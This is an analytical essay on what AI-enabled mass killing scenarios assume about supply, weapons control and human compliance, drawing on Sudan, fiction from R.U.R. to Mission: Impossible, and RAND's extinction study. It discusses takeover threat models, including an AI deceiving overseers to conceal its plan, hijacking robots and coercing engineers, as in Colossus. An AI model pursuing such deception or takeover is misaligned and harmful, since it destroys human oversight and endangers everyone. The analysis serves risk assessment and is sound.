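# What AI-enabled mass killing scenarios assume about logistics, weapons and human compliance

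## What is an AI-enabled mass killing scenario, and what does it have to assume?

An AI-enabled mass killing scenario describes how artificial intelligence could help to carry out a mass killing, either as a tool people use or by acting on its own. Mass killing means the intentional killing of a very large number of noncombatants, meaning people who belong to no armed force and pose no immediate threat to anyone. Novelists and film-makers have told such stories for decades. Security analysts and AI researchers now write them too, some to warn people and others to find out whether such a killing is possible.

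Every AI-enabled mass killing scenario assumes that weapons and machines stay supplied and in working order, and that a person, group or AI system gains control of enough of them. It also assumes that the people whose work the killing still requires will do it, out of conviction or fear, or because they do not know what they are part of. How demanding these assumptions are depends mostly on how many people die in the scenario, and writers on AI risk sometimes apply evidence from one scale of killing to another where it no longer holds.

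### Four scales of killing

"Massacre" has no agreed threshold, but it usually means killing many people in one place within hours or days. A recent example is the assault on El Fasher, a city in Sudan's Darfur region. On 26 October 2025, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with Sudan's army, fired heavy weapons into a crowd of about 1,000 people sheltering in a university dormitory and killed around 500. Investigators from the UN human rights office documented more than 6,000 killings in the first three days of the assault and believe the full toll is significantly higher, according to UN Geneva's *‘Like a scene out of a horror movie’* (2026).

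Whether that is already a mass killing depends on the definition. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, requires at least 50,000 deaths within five years. The Early Warning Project, which forecasts atrocities for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, requires at least 1,000 noncombatant deaths in one country within a year, and an armed group inside the country must have targeted the victims as members of a particular group. El Fasher meets the Project's definition if at least one in six of the documented dead was a civilian whom the RSF targeted in this way. The documented death toll for those three days is about an eighth of Valentino's threshold.

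The Early Warning Project's *What Constitutes a Mass Killing?* acknowledges that the question has no single right answer. The project leaves out killings by foreign armies, for instance, because wars between states have been too rare since 1945 to model well. Its count would therefore miss an AI-directed campaign from abroad, whatever the death toll. Valentino's threshold seems more useful for judging AI scenarios, since a single paramilitary force can cross the project's in days.

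The project's definition counts deaths from forced starvation, forced labour and the destruction of medical supplies, so long as the perpetrators could reasonably have expected people to die widely. Perpetrators therefore don't have to shoot every victim, because they can cause many of the deaths by controlling food and roads. The RSF, for example, besieged El Fasher for eighteen months before it took the city.

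Genocide is a legal category distinguished by intent. Article II of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) defines it as certain acts intended to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group because it is that group. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and some of the acts, such as measures to prevent births, need not kill anyone. Political opponents and social classes are not among the protected groups, which is largely why some mass killings are not legally genocides. In his review of *Final Solutions*, Gregory Stanton counts only three of Valentino's eight case studies as genocides in the legal sense. The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) concluded that the killings in El Fasher were indicators of "a genocidal path".

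Mass killing and genocide can still be grouped together because they make similar practical demands. Both require leaders who want the killing, an armed force willing to do it and a working economy to feed and equip that force. Valentino finds that the impulse usually comes from a small group of powerful leaders, and that the killing often goes ahead without the active support of the wider society. Neither requires self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough machines and industry to maintain and reproduce themselves without human work. At this scale, AI can help perpetrators in more modest ways that are much closer to current technology. *Technological Change and the UN Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes*, a paper from the Stimson Center, a US policy institute, argues that new surveillance technology makes it easier for perpetrators to track and monitor their victims.

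Global catastrophe is the loosest of the terms. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's research review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people today. The term doesn't require intent, so it includes disasters that nobody wanted. Men with rifles cannot plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people, but a weapon whose effects spread far beyond its target might. One team of modellers cited in the review estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, chiefly through famine after smoke dimmed the sun. Another team expects much less soot and milder effects. If the first estimate is roughly right, the killers would not need to supply or repair anything after the opening exchange, but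 they would need control of a small number of extraordinarily destructive weapons.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans. Killing the last fraction of a per cent is a different kind of problem from causing a global catastrophe. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a cause of death that was 99.99 per cent lethal would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments in which humans live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, while people failed to understand and respond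 to it. An omnicidal campaign must therefore keep finding dispersed survivors who are hiding from it, even after the economy that equipped it has collapsed.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory disputes that this is much of an obstacle. It replies to Vermeer that historical genocides show how easily a ruler who controls a population can kill it off with low technology, and that an AI that had taken control for good could spread the killing over as long as it liked. The appeal to genocides is weak. The perpetrators' societies went on growing food and making ammunition because most of their members were not targeted. The argument from time is better, because an AI with centuries at its disposal could build its own industry first and look for survivors later. But the scenario then depends entirely on takeover, meaning that an AI system (or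 a small group using one) gains control that others can no longer reverse, and the argument gives no new reason to believe this would happen.

### Who intends the killing, and who does it

Critch and Tsimerman sort omnicides by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI, or nobody. Who carries it out can vary independently. At El Fasher, humans both intended the killing and carried it out. A government that intended to kill a minority but did not trust its soldiers to fire could send autonomous weapons instead. The Existential Risk Observatory imagines the reverse, in which an AI in power orders one part of the population to kill the other. In films, a machine usually both intends the killing and carries it out, which is the scenario that requires the most explanation.

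Deaths that nobody intends could amount to omnicide in Critch and Tsimerman's sense, but they would not be a mass killing in Valentino's. This could happen, for example, if an automated economy gradually crowded out the farmland that people depend on.

Evidence that an AI might come to want people dead does not show that it could cause their deaths. Showing that machines could kill on a large scale also leaves open whose orders they would follow. Intent matters most for prevention and for law. Article IV of the United Nations Genocide Convention provides for the punishment of rulers, public officials and private individuals, so if an AI committed genocide, a prosecutor would have to look for the people who built, released or served it. Whether a scenario could work depends on how the killing would be carried out.

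### Three questions to put to any scenario

A mass killing scenario has to assume some way of supplying, moving and repairing the means of killing. Drones run out of charge and munitions, vehicles break down, and data centres need electricity and spare parts. At present people provide nearly all of this. A force that kills part of a population can draw on the work of everyone else, including outsiders. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was relying on that dependence when he called on other states to halt the supply of weapons to the war in Sudan. A campaign to kill everyone would destroy its own suppliers. A scenario can avoid this problem by assuming that the killing is quick enough for existing stocks to suffice, that some people are kept alive to work until the end, or that the AI is self-sufficient. Each of these is a large claim, and they are not interchangeable. For example,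 stocks that suffice for a week do not help with survivors who hold out for a decade.

A mass killing scenario that relies on existing weapons has to assume that the AI can make them fire. An AI that possesses a weapon, or has access to a network near it, may still be unable to use it. Orders to use weapons are given, checked and carried out through command and control, which consists of people, rules and equipment. Vermeer considers what would happen if an AI "somehow acquired the ability" to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and concludes that some people would probably survive. He could reasonably assume that ability because he was testing whether the weapons could cause extinction. A novelist or forecaster who wants readers to believe the whole sequence has to explain how the AI acquired it. "The AI hacks the arsenal" is not enough, because states designed the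 system so that no single actor could set it off unnoticed. Scenarios that use conventional forces need a similar explanation, though it may differ between armies or types of drone.

A scenario has to explain which people must still cooperate and why they would. Compliance covers everyone who does what a killing campaign needs, whether from belief, obedience, fear, pay or ignorance. That includes the people who shoot, but also a driver who delivers fuel to a base and may not know what it is for. Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim itself, control of the physical systems, human help and concealment, and the capacity to carry on without people. The AI would therefore need people for one stage of the plan but not for the next. A scenario has to explain how it gets to the second stage without the helpers noticing, or without their being able to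 do anything about it.

A scenario's assumptions about compliance and logistics constrain one another. Replacing reluctant people with machines solves the compliance problem but creates a supply problem, since every machine needs power, parts and maintenance. Relying on people eases the supply problem but requires their compliance. A scenario that combines a loyal robot army with the simpler logistics of a human one has to explain who services the robots.

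### One drone under three kinds of control

Much of the argument about compliance concerns how much of the decision to attack is still left to a person. Suppose an armed drone is watching a road and a lorry comes along.

When a drone is remotely controlled, a person watches the lorry on a screen through the drone's camera, decides whether it is a lawful target, and chooses whether to fire the drone's weapon.

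A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the formal decision. The system compares the lorry with stored records, marks it as a probable ammunition carrier and proposes an attack, which an officer approves or rejects.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. For example, an operator might switch on a drone and give it an area to search and a description of the vehicles to look for. If the drone finds a lorry that fits the description an hour later, it strikes it. The operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News.

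The drone and the lorry are the same in all three cases, so an onlooker could not tell the cases apart. This makes statistics on drone warfare hard to interpret. UN Geneva's *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026) reports that drones caused more than 80 per cent of civilian deaths in the war in the first four months of 2026 and killed at least 880 people. These figures do not show how much autonomy the drones had, and A News notes that public information often leaves the degree of human involvement in an attack unclear.

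Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about which weapons count as autonomous. In *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, provisionally agreed that a lethal autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a human sets the target's parameters beforehand, so the definition covers the drone that is given a description of a lorry. The text that states adopted in September 2026 kept the core of this definition, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The text is not binding, and at a review conference in November the member states gave the experts two more years without deciding whether binding rules will follow.

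They also disagree about what a human check consists of. In the September text they affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Turkey's delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that "control" should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch regrets in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text's final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those properties matter because an officer who can neither predict what a system will do nor find out why it proposed a target has little basis for refusing.

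A person in the loop is a real check when they have time to review the target, some information that does not come from the same software, the authority to refuse, and a refusal would stop the attack. Without these conditions, their approval is closer to a formality. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, can weaken human oversight even where the rules are sound. Critics of Israel's war in Gaza say something like this happened there. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), whose title takes a side in an unresolved legal dispute, cites press reports that Israel used a database to produce lists of people to kill. The Lemkin Institute, an advocacy group, describes human oversight of algorithmic targeting as "minimal at best". These accusations come from committed opponents, and knowing how long officers spent on each name and how many names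 they removed would help test them.

The check can also fail without any software involved, because it protects the victims only if the officer is willing to refuse. He may have ample time, good information and full authority, and still approve the attack because he wants the people in the lorry dead. At El Fasher, RSF fighters summarily executed men and boys whom they accused of collaborating with the army, often on the basis of ethnicity.

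## How does fiction portray machines that kill populations, and what does it leave out?

Stories about killer machines rarely include an officer who approves an attack because he wants the victims dead. Usually the machine wants them dead, so the writer must also give it the means to kill them. Some writers explain those means carefully, and the most careful stories are often the oldest. The familiar plot in which a computer seizes every missile at once tends to come with the least explanation.

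### Who keeps the machines running

The word "robot" comes from Karel Capek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 Czech play. Capek's robots are workers that a factory assembles from artificial flesh. When they revolt, they order one another to kill every human but spare the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and then go back to work. The robots already run the ships. When a mail boat reaches the island factory exactly on time, the managers inside take this as proof that people have won, but the boat carries only bales of the robots' manifesto.

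The robots need people only because they don't know how to make more robots. The managers are counting on this. Domin, who runs the company, expects to escape with the manuscript that describes the process and dictate terms within a month. He doesn't know that his wife burned both copies that morning. In the epilogue, the robots have mined a billion tons of coal in a year and run out of room for everything they have made, but eight million of them died that year and they expect to die out within twenty years.

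In Capek's R.U.R., the robots spare one man, Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do, and they order him to build for them. But he is a builder, and the robots turn out to need a biochemist. They search the world for other survivors and find none. The killing fails because they kept the wrong worker alive. Any AI that planned to outlive humanity would also have to know in advance which human knowledge it would need.

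Capek explains less carefully how the robots found everyone. They outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, which would help, but their leader says only that ships and expeditions went everywhere and met nobody.

*Second Variety* (Philip K. Dick, 1953) depicts weapons factories that no longer need people. Six years into a war that has burned most of Europe and North America, the American side has moved its government and remaining industry to the Moon. Its old munitions plants, deep underground behind Soviet lines, now make "claws", small bladed robots that hunt anything warm. Technicians on the Moon work on the early designs. Later the claws repair themselves and the factories design new types, while people stay away because of the danger.

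Unlike many later writers, Dick explains how some industry survived the war. The plants were underground and were already making weapons. He is much vaguer about their supplies. A buried plant could run on its stocks for a while, but one that keeps developing larger and more intricate robots needs metal, new tools and a great deal of electricity. Dick returned to the supply problem in "Autofac" (1955), in which automatic factories control the economy after another war. The human survivors discover that the factories are short of tungsten and use a heap of it to start a fight between two of the factories.

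In the 2017 PlayStation game *Horizon Zero Dawn*, a company builds war robots that copy themselves and can run on biological matter. A fault makes one swarm stop responding to orders, there is no override, and the machines devour all life on Earth. According to the fan-written Horizon Wiki, the designers meant the robots to burn organic matter only when an enemy had cut their normal fuel supply, but the swarm made it the default as its numbers grew. The largest model builds new units while the smaller ones bring it fuel. An engineer in the game calculates that the swarm will have consumed the biosphere in fifteen months.

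The premise is clever because the robots' ability to use organic matter as fuel, which ends up killing everyone, began as a sensible solution to a supply problem. The swarm also doesn't need to hunt down people in hiding, who can't survive for long once everything else on the planet is dead. It will eventually run out of fuel, but that doesn't matter if everyone is dead by then. The premise doesn't explain where the robots get their parts. Organic matter can provide energy, but a war robot also needs metals and computer chips. According to the wiki, the robots can rebuild one another from memory, but this gives them only the design and not the materials.

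### How the machines get the weapons

The plot of Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a comedy about nuclear war, involves no hacking. A deranged American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has a doomsday machine, made of buried bombs connected to computers that will set them off under certain conditions or if anyone tries to disarm them. The Soviets built it because it cost a small fraction of a year's defence spending and because they feared that the Americans were building one too.

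Strangelove, the president's weapons adviser, explains the theory. A threat of retaliation deters an enemy only if he believes it, and he is more likely to believe in a response that no frightened politician can call off. The machine therefore can't deter anyone while it is secret, and the Soviet premier had planned to announce it on Monday.

Dan Lindley (2009) asks in his film teaching notes whether any state would cede control of its weapons to computers and sensors. At the start of Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American president hands the country's missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain, on the theory that a machine will not act out of panic or anger. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart and links up with it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers fire missiles until the governments restore it.

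The later part of the film handles logistics even better. Colossus cannot service missiles, so engineers use scheduled maintenance as cover to replace the parts that would set off the warheads. Colossus notices and detonates warheads in their silos. It depends on people but can still control them because it can punish them faster than they can disarm it. Colossus takes over without being self-sufficient, but its control would last only as long as the threat worked.

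In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), officials replace missile crews with a computer because people have refused to fire. The crews received what they believed was a real order to launch, and 22 per cent failed to carry it out. A teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into the computer and starts what he thinks is one of them. The computer first fills the commanders' screens with a Soviet attack that isn't happening, and they come close to retaliating. When they don't retaliate, it tries to work out the launch code. To launch the missiles, it has to either deceive the people who have authority over them or acquire that authority, and both take time.

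James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) explains the extermination in a few lines of dialogue. A soldier from the future says that the military trusted a defence computer with everything, and that it then became intelligent and decided within a microsecond to exterminate humanity. *Terminator 2* (1991) gives a better explanation. The computer, Skynet, fires American missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. Skynet therefore needs to control only one arsenal, because Russian officers following their own orders fire the other.

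In Christopher McQuarrie's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity takes over the arsenals of the nuclear powers one after another, and the American president has to decide whether to strike the other nuclear states while she still can. The film assumes that the same software could get into all of these arsenals within days, even though they belong to rival governments with different equipment and procedures. McQuarrie does see that a nuclear war would also destroy the computers on which the Entity runs, so it wants to shelter in a data vault in South Africa first. The vault would still need power and spare parts to keep the Entity running.

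### Who still has to obey

In *WarGames*, a drill takes place in an underground launch centre where two officers must each turn a key. One of them, a captain, has an order that appears genuine but wants to speak to somebody on the telephone before he kills millions of people. The other points a pistol at him. Officials treat the captain's hesitation as a defect in the system, although most viewers will think he is the only one acting sanely. Only historical evidence can show how often real soldiers refuse, but the film is right that one officer can stop a launch that requires both keys.

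*Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014) has a similar scene, but the refusal fails. Conspirators inside a security agency have built three flying warships to kill millions of people an algorithm has identified as likely opponents. Most of the staff don't know this until Captain America tells them over the loudspeakers. A technician then refuses to start the launch, even with a gun to his head. A fight breaks out, and a conspirator launches the ships himself. The technician is as brave as the captain in the earlier scene and better informed, but someone else can start the launch without him. Writers who want a refusal to matter have to invent a launch procedure that requires the cooperation of the person refusing.

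The bomber crew in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* shows how much harm obedience can do. A missile damages their plane and knocks out its radio, so they miss the order recalling the American bombers. When the bomb doors jam, the commander tries the backup circuits, emergency power and the manual override without success, then climbs into the bomb bay and splices the wires by hand. The film's doomsday machine is automatic, but the bomb that threatens to set it off falls because the commander is conscientious enough to repair the doors. The essay *Fail Safe (1964) and Dr. Strangelove (1964)* similarly describes the soldiers in *Fail Safe*, a more solemn film, as "an extension of a faulty technological apparatus" because they carry on even when relatives plead with them that the mission is a mistake.

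Charlie Brooker's "Men Against Fire" (2016), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, imagines a technology that removes soldiers' reluctance to kill. An implant makes soldiers see the people they hunt as snarling monsters, so they comply without knowing that they are killing humans. An army psychologist explains that soldiers in earlier wars often avoided shooting the enemy, and that the implant overcomes this. The local villagers have no implants and see ordinary human faces, yet they also hate the people being hunted and want the army to deal with them, so their compliance comes from belief and needs no new technology.

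The machines in *The Terminator* rely on fear. They round up survivors into camps and keep some alive to load bodies. James Cameron never explains why machines with automated factories need people for this, but keeping a starving prisoner may take fewer resources than building another robot.

Deception appears most often in Dick's work. In *Second Variety*, the claws get into bunkers by imitating a wounded soldier or a small boy with a teddy bear, and the first one inside lets in the rest. The American side's last refuge is on the Moon, which the claws cannot reach unaided. An American major gives his emergency rocket, and the signal that will guide it to the base, to a woman who has promised to send help, not knowing that she is a claw. In *The Penultimate Truth* (1964), a whole workforce is deceived into helping. Most people live in underground shelters and build military robots for a war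 that has ended, because a small ruling class on the surface keeps telling them that the war is still going on.

*Horizon Zero Dawn* also uses belief to explain why people help the machine. Centuries after the swarm has shut down, a second AI, HADES, tries to reactivate it. The old robots are buried and HADES can't dig them up itself, so, according to Horizon Wiki, it poses as a god to the losing side in a civil war. Its followers dig up some of the machines and fight to capture a transmitter for it. A wandering scholar organises the cult in exchange for ancient knowledge.

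### What the stories explain and what they skip

In the table, "explained" means the writers give a cause an audience could examine, "shown" means the thing appears without any account of how it works, and "skipped" means it does not appear.

| Work | Supply and repair | Control of weapons | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Explained: robots run all industry but cannot make robots | Explained: governments had trained them as soldiers | Shown: one builder, spared and put to work |
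| *Second Variety* (1953) | Shown: buried automatic factories, source of materials unclear | Explained: a losing army built and released them | Explained: robots pose as people who need help |
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | Skipped for the doomsday machine; shown for the bomber, repaired by hand | Explained: a government automated its own bombs | Explained: a crew that cannot hear the recall |
| *Colossus* (1970) | Explained: people service the missiles | Explained: the president hands them over | Explained: obedience under nuclear threat |
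| *WarGames* (1983) | Skipped | Explained: a computer replaces the crews, then hunts for the code | Explained: officers refuse; false warnings nearly fool the rest |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Shown: automated factories | Shown: the military trusted the computer with everything | Shown: prisoners load bodies |
| *The Winter Soldier* (2014) | Skipped | Explained: conspirators inside the agency build the ships | Explained: most staff are ignorant; one refuses in vain |
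| "Men Against Fire" (2016) | Skipped | Skipped: an ordinary army already has its rifles | Explained: implants for soldiers, hatred among villagers |
| *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) | Explained for fuel; shown for parts | Explained: the maker allowed no override | Explained: a cult digs for a false god |
| *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | Skipped, apart from a shelter for the AI | Shown: arsenals fall one by one | Shown: believers inside governments |

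Ten works are far too few to represent the genre, and most were chosen because they handle at least one of the assumptions well. Even so, the supply column is by far the weakest. Factories that need no suppliers recur from Dick's claws to Skynet, and only Capek builds a plot around something the machines cannot make. This is probably because a shortage of bearings, which develops over months in a warehouse, is harder to dramatize than a refusal at gunpoint, which takes two minutes of screen time and needs no background.

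The other recurring shortcut is instant control. Skynet and the Entity both have it, and so do the robots in *Horizon*, which can take over an enemy's automated weapons. Where writers do explain control, the machines generally get their weapons from the owners. One of Capek's characters curses "old Europe" for teaching robots to fight. Dick's soldiers say the Russians would have invented the claws if they hadn't, and Kubrick's ambassador talks of a "doomsday gap". In these stories people arm the machines for reasons that made sense to them at the time. That is easier to believe than machines breaking into weapons systems, and more useful for deciding what to prevent.

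Most of the stories also assume that thousands of machines will stay united, a large assumption that usually passes without comment. Capek's managers recognise the importance of unity too late, and plan to open a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language, so that robots from different factories will hate one another and never combine against humanity. At the end of *Second Variety*, the major realises that one type of claw has built a bomb to use against the others.

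Slow killing, like the RSF's siege of El Fasher, is nearly absent from these ten works. Only the *Horizon* swarm kills mainly by destroying what people need to live. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* comes closest to killing everyone at once, but even there Strangelove proposes keeping several hundred thousand people alive in mineshafts for a century.

### Do such stories mislead people about AI?

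*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, examines about 300 works and identifies four hopes for AI, each paired with a fear. For example, people hope machines will free them from work but fear becoming obsolete. In another pair, dominance and uprising, people want AI to give them power over others but fear it will turn that power on them. *Colossus* and *R.U.R.* fit this pair closely, since in both the weapon that threatens everyone first gave someone an advantage.

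For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then surveyed 1,078 people in Britain about the eight hopes and fears. Only two, AI that makes life easier and AI that extends it, produced more excitement than concern. The survey shows that anxiety about AI is widespread and matches the themes of fiction. It cannot show that fiction causes the anxiety, because people who had never seen *The Terminator* might also dislike the idea of a machine uprising.

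One case of influence is better documented, though it concerns a president and not the public. Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether anyone could break into military computers like that. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year. He had responded to the film's most realistic element, a teenager with a modem, rather than to the computer that tries to finish its game.

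Sceptics object that stories of machine rebellion draw attention away from weapons that follow human commands. Popular Science's 2013 article *Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You* makes part of this case against journalism. One headline it criticises called an unarmed robot, meant for a disaster-relief contest, "definitely terrifying". Another said America wanted drones that could kill without humans, although the experts in the report mostly dismissed the idea. The article argues that reporters had enough to do covering the remotely piloted drones that were already firing missiles at people.

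The article's complaint about headlines holds up well, but its main prediction does not. According to the article, nobody was on record as wanting autonomous weapons, and using them would take the "combined lunacy" of hundreds if not thousands of politicians, soldiers and researchers. This assumption about compliance is shaky because sane people can disagree about what counts as human control, as the diplomats negotiating over such weapons still do.

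The objection is only partly fair to fiction. It applies to *The Terminator*, where the machines rebel, and to the many news stories that borrow its imagery. But nothing rebels in "Men Against Fire" or in *The Winter Soldier*, where the warships follow their list exactly. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* also works as designed, as do the weapons in the campaign film *Slaughterbots*. A viewer who had seen only *The Terminator* would have little idea what to ask about the drones that kill civilians in Sudan. Remembering the technician who refuses to launch the warships in *The Winter Soldier* might at least lead them to ask who could have refused to launch the drones, and whether it would have made any difference.

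## What did RAND find an AI would need to cause extinction?

Most of these stories show the killing begin but don't explain how the machines would finish it. In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI that set out to kill every human could succeed.

The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) uses RAND's report to reassure readers, but the Existential Risk Observatory calls the report's main conclusion "vastly overconfident".

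### A hypothesis meant to be refuted

The RAND team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe them out. The team tried to refute the hypothesis by finding one convincing scenario. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

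Vermeer's hypothesis is a better starting point than most forecasts have, because it at least specifies what would count against it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, and that predictions of extinction often aren't. Vermeer has a similar complaint. The Los Angeles Times reports that he called such predictions "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold.

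But failing to find such a scenario proves much less than finding one would. The team examined only nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate). The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those three. That is a fair objection to treating the report as proof of safety. It weakens the list of requirements drawn from the three cases less, because an AI using another method would probably still need physical equipment and people or machines to run it.

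### What the team found

One of RAND's two arguments about nuclear war concerns access to the weapons. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND's report concludes that safeguards in command and control prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present". This could change if governments gave AI a part in launch decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

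The other argument is about the weapons' effects. Vermeer expects some people to survive even the launch of all 12,000-odd warheads, because there are too few to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This argument depends on the size of the arsenals and on physics, so it is harder to undermine than the argument about access, which a government could undo with one bad decision. However, climate modellers still disagree about the soot.

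The team could not determine whether a pathogen was a likely extinction risk but wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility", according to a passage of its report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Even a disease that was 99.99 per cent lethal would leave more than 800,000 people alive. If a few thousand are enough to revive the species, the killers would then have to find and kill more than 99 per cent of those survivors, many of whom would have isolated themselves. The Los Angeles Times says the team thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out, but the report is more cautious than that, at least on pathogens.

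Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but RAND concluded that a deliberate, industrial-scale effort could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, RAND called this "a true extinction threat" but said it was unclear what AI would contribute. Whoever attempted it would have to run a huge manufacturing operation while hiding its purpose and effects from international monitors. AI's role is less obvious here than in the other scenarios, but the threat is a reason to monitor the atmosphere whoever is responsible.

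The survivor numbers are not safety margins, and RAND doesn't present them as such. It notes that an actor might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. It also warns that a small population left after economic collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Eight hundred thousand people scattered across the world in isolated groups, without medicine or trade, might be enough for the species to recover, or they might die out over the following centuries even if nobody hunted them.

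### Four requirements and three assumptions

The team used these cases to identify four requirements for an AI to cause extinction deliberately. Three correspond to the assumptions about weapons, compliance and logistics in every mass killing scenario.

| RAND's requirement | What it involves | Matching assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Aiming at extinction and persisting with it | None: it concerns intent |
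| Control of key physical systems | Operating the weapons or factories that create the threat | Control of weapons, and part of supply |
| Persuading or deceiving people | Getting help, and hiding the plan from everyone else | Compliance |
| Operating without human maintainers | Continuing to run and act after society collapses | Supply and repair |

The match is loose in places, because RAND's requirement about people includes concealment as well as the compliance of those who take part. The RSF did not need to hide its siege from the people of El Fasher, because they were too weak to break it. An AI that planned to kill everyone would have generals, engineers and heads of government among its targets, and would have to keep them from noticing the plan while they could still stop it.

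However, an AI could get people to act by means other than persuasion and deception. The computer in *Colossus* keeps its engineers at work through fear, and the Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI might hire people to do whatever its machines could not.

### Why the plan fails if one is missing

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four capabilities would fail to cause extinction. He gives different reasons for each capability, and some are stronger than others.

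According to RAND, the AI needs the objective of causing extinction because none of the three scenarios could kill everyone by accident. Survivors adapt, so something has to keep pursuing them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, appear to contradict this by arguing that catastrophic risk from AI requires neither hostility nor an explicit intention to harm. The two claims are partly compatible, because an AI could meet RAND's requirement without malice if it aimed to kill everyone as a step towards some other goal. But RAND did not examine slow, unintended harms, such as the loss of farmland to an automated economy. The team showed that the objective is necessary for three methods, which is a narrower result than Vermeer's summary suggests.

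Control of physical systems is the least controversial requirement, since software can kill people only by moving something or getting a person to move it. This requirement may become easier to meet. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI could one day control the world's robots, and that a software update might be enough to make millions of them serve an adversary. They see the danger in combining advanced AI with robots that move freely, handle objects well and carry their own computers. They recommend more specialised designs, so that a hijacked robot could do only one job. RAND also ran an exercise on a robot insurgency, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

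The extinction report says an AI would need either people or generally capable robots for physical work, according to The Sociable. An AI with enough good robots would therefore need less human help, though it would still have to hide its intentions until it was too strong to stop. In the report's pathogen scenario, humans would still oversee and carry out the attack, according to CityNews.

The last requirement follows from the first. If the AI has to pursue survivors, it must still be running after most people are dead, and the report expects the infrastructure AI now depends on to have shut down by then. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes one speaker's similar argument that an AI unable to sustain itself would fail along with civilisation, while some humans survived. Whether and when AI could become self-sufficient is a separate dispute.

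Vermeer's rule looks too strict for geoengineering. According to The Sociable, the minimum capabilities the report gives for that method are running the manufacturing, concealing it, and having the objective, and they do not include operating without maintainers. This makes sense, because a planet made hot enough stays hot whether or not any computer still works. An AI that did not need to outlive its victims could start the process and then break down. The fourth requirement therefore applies to campaigns that need follow-up, including the pathogen scenario and most of the killing in fiction, but perhaps not to every method.

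RAND does not rule out an AI with all four capabilities, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build one, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He prefers safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic monitoring, which would all be useful even if AI never became a threat.

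### What happens when the requirements are multiplied

RAND listed necessary conditions but did not estimate a probability for each and multiply them. Doing so is risky, as a made-up example shows.

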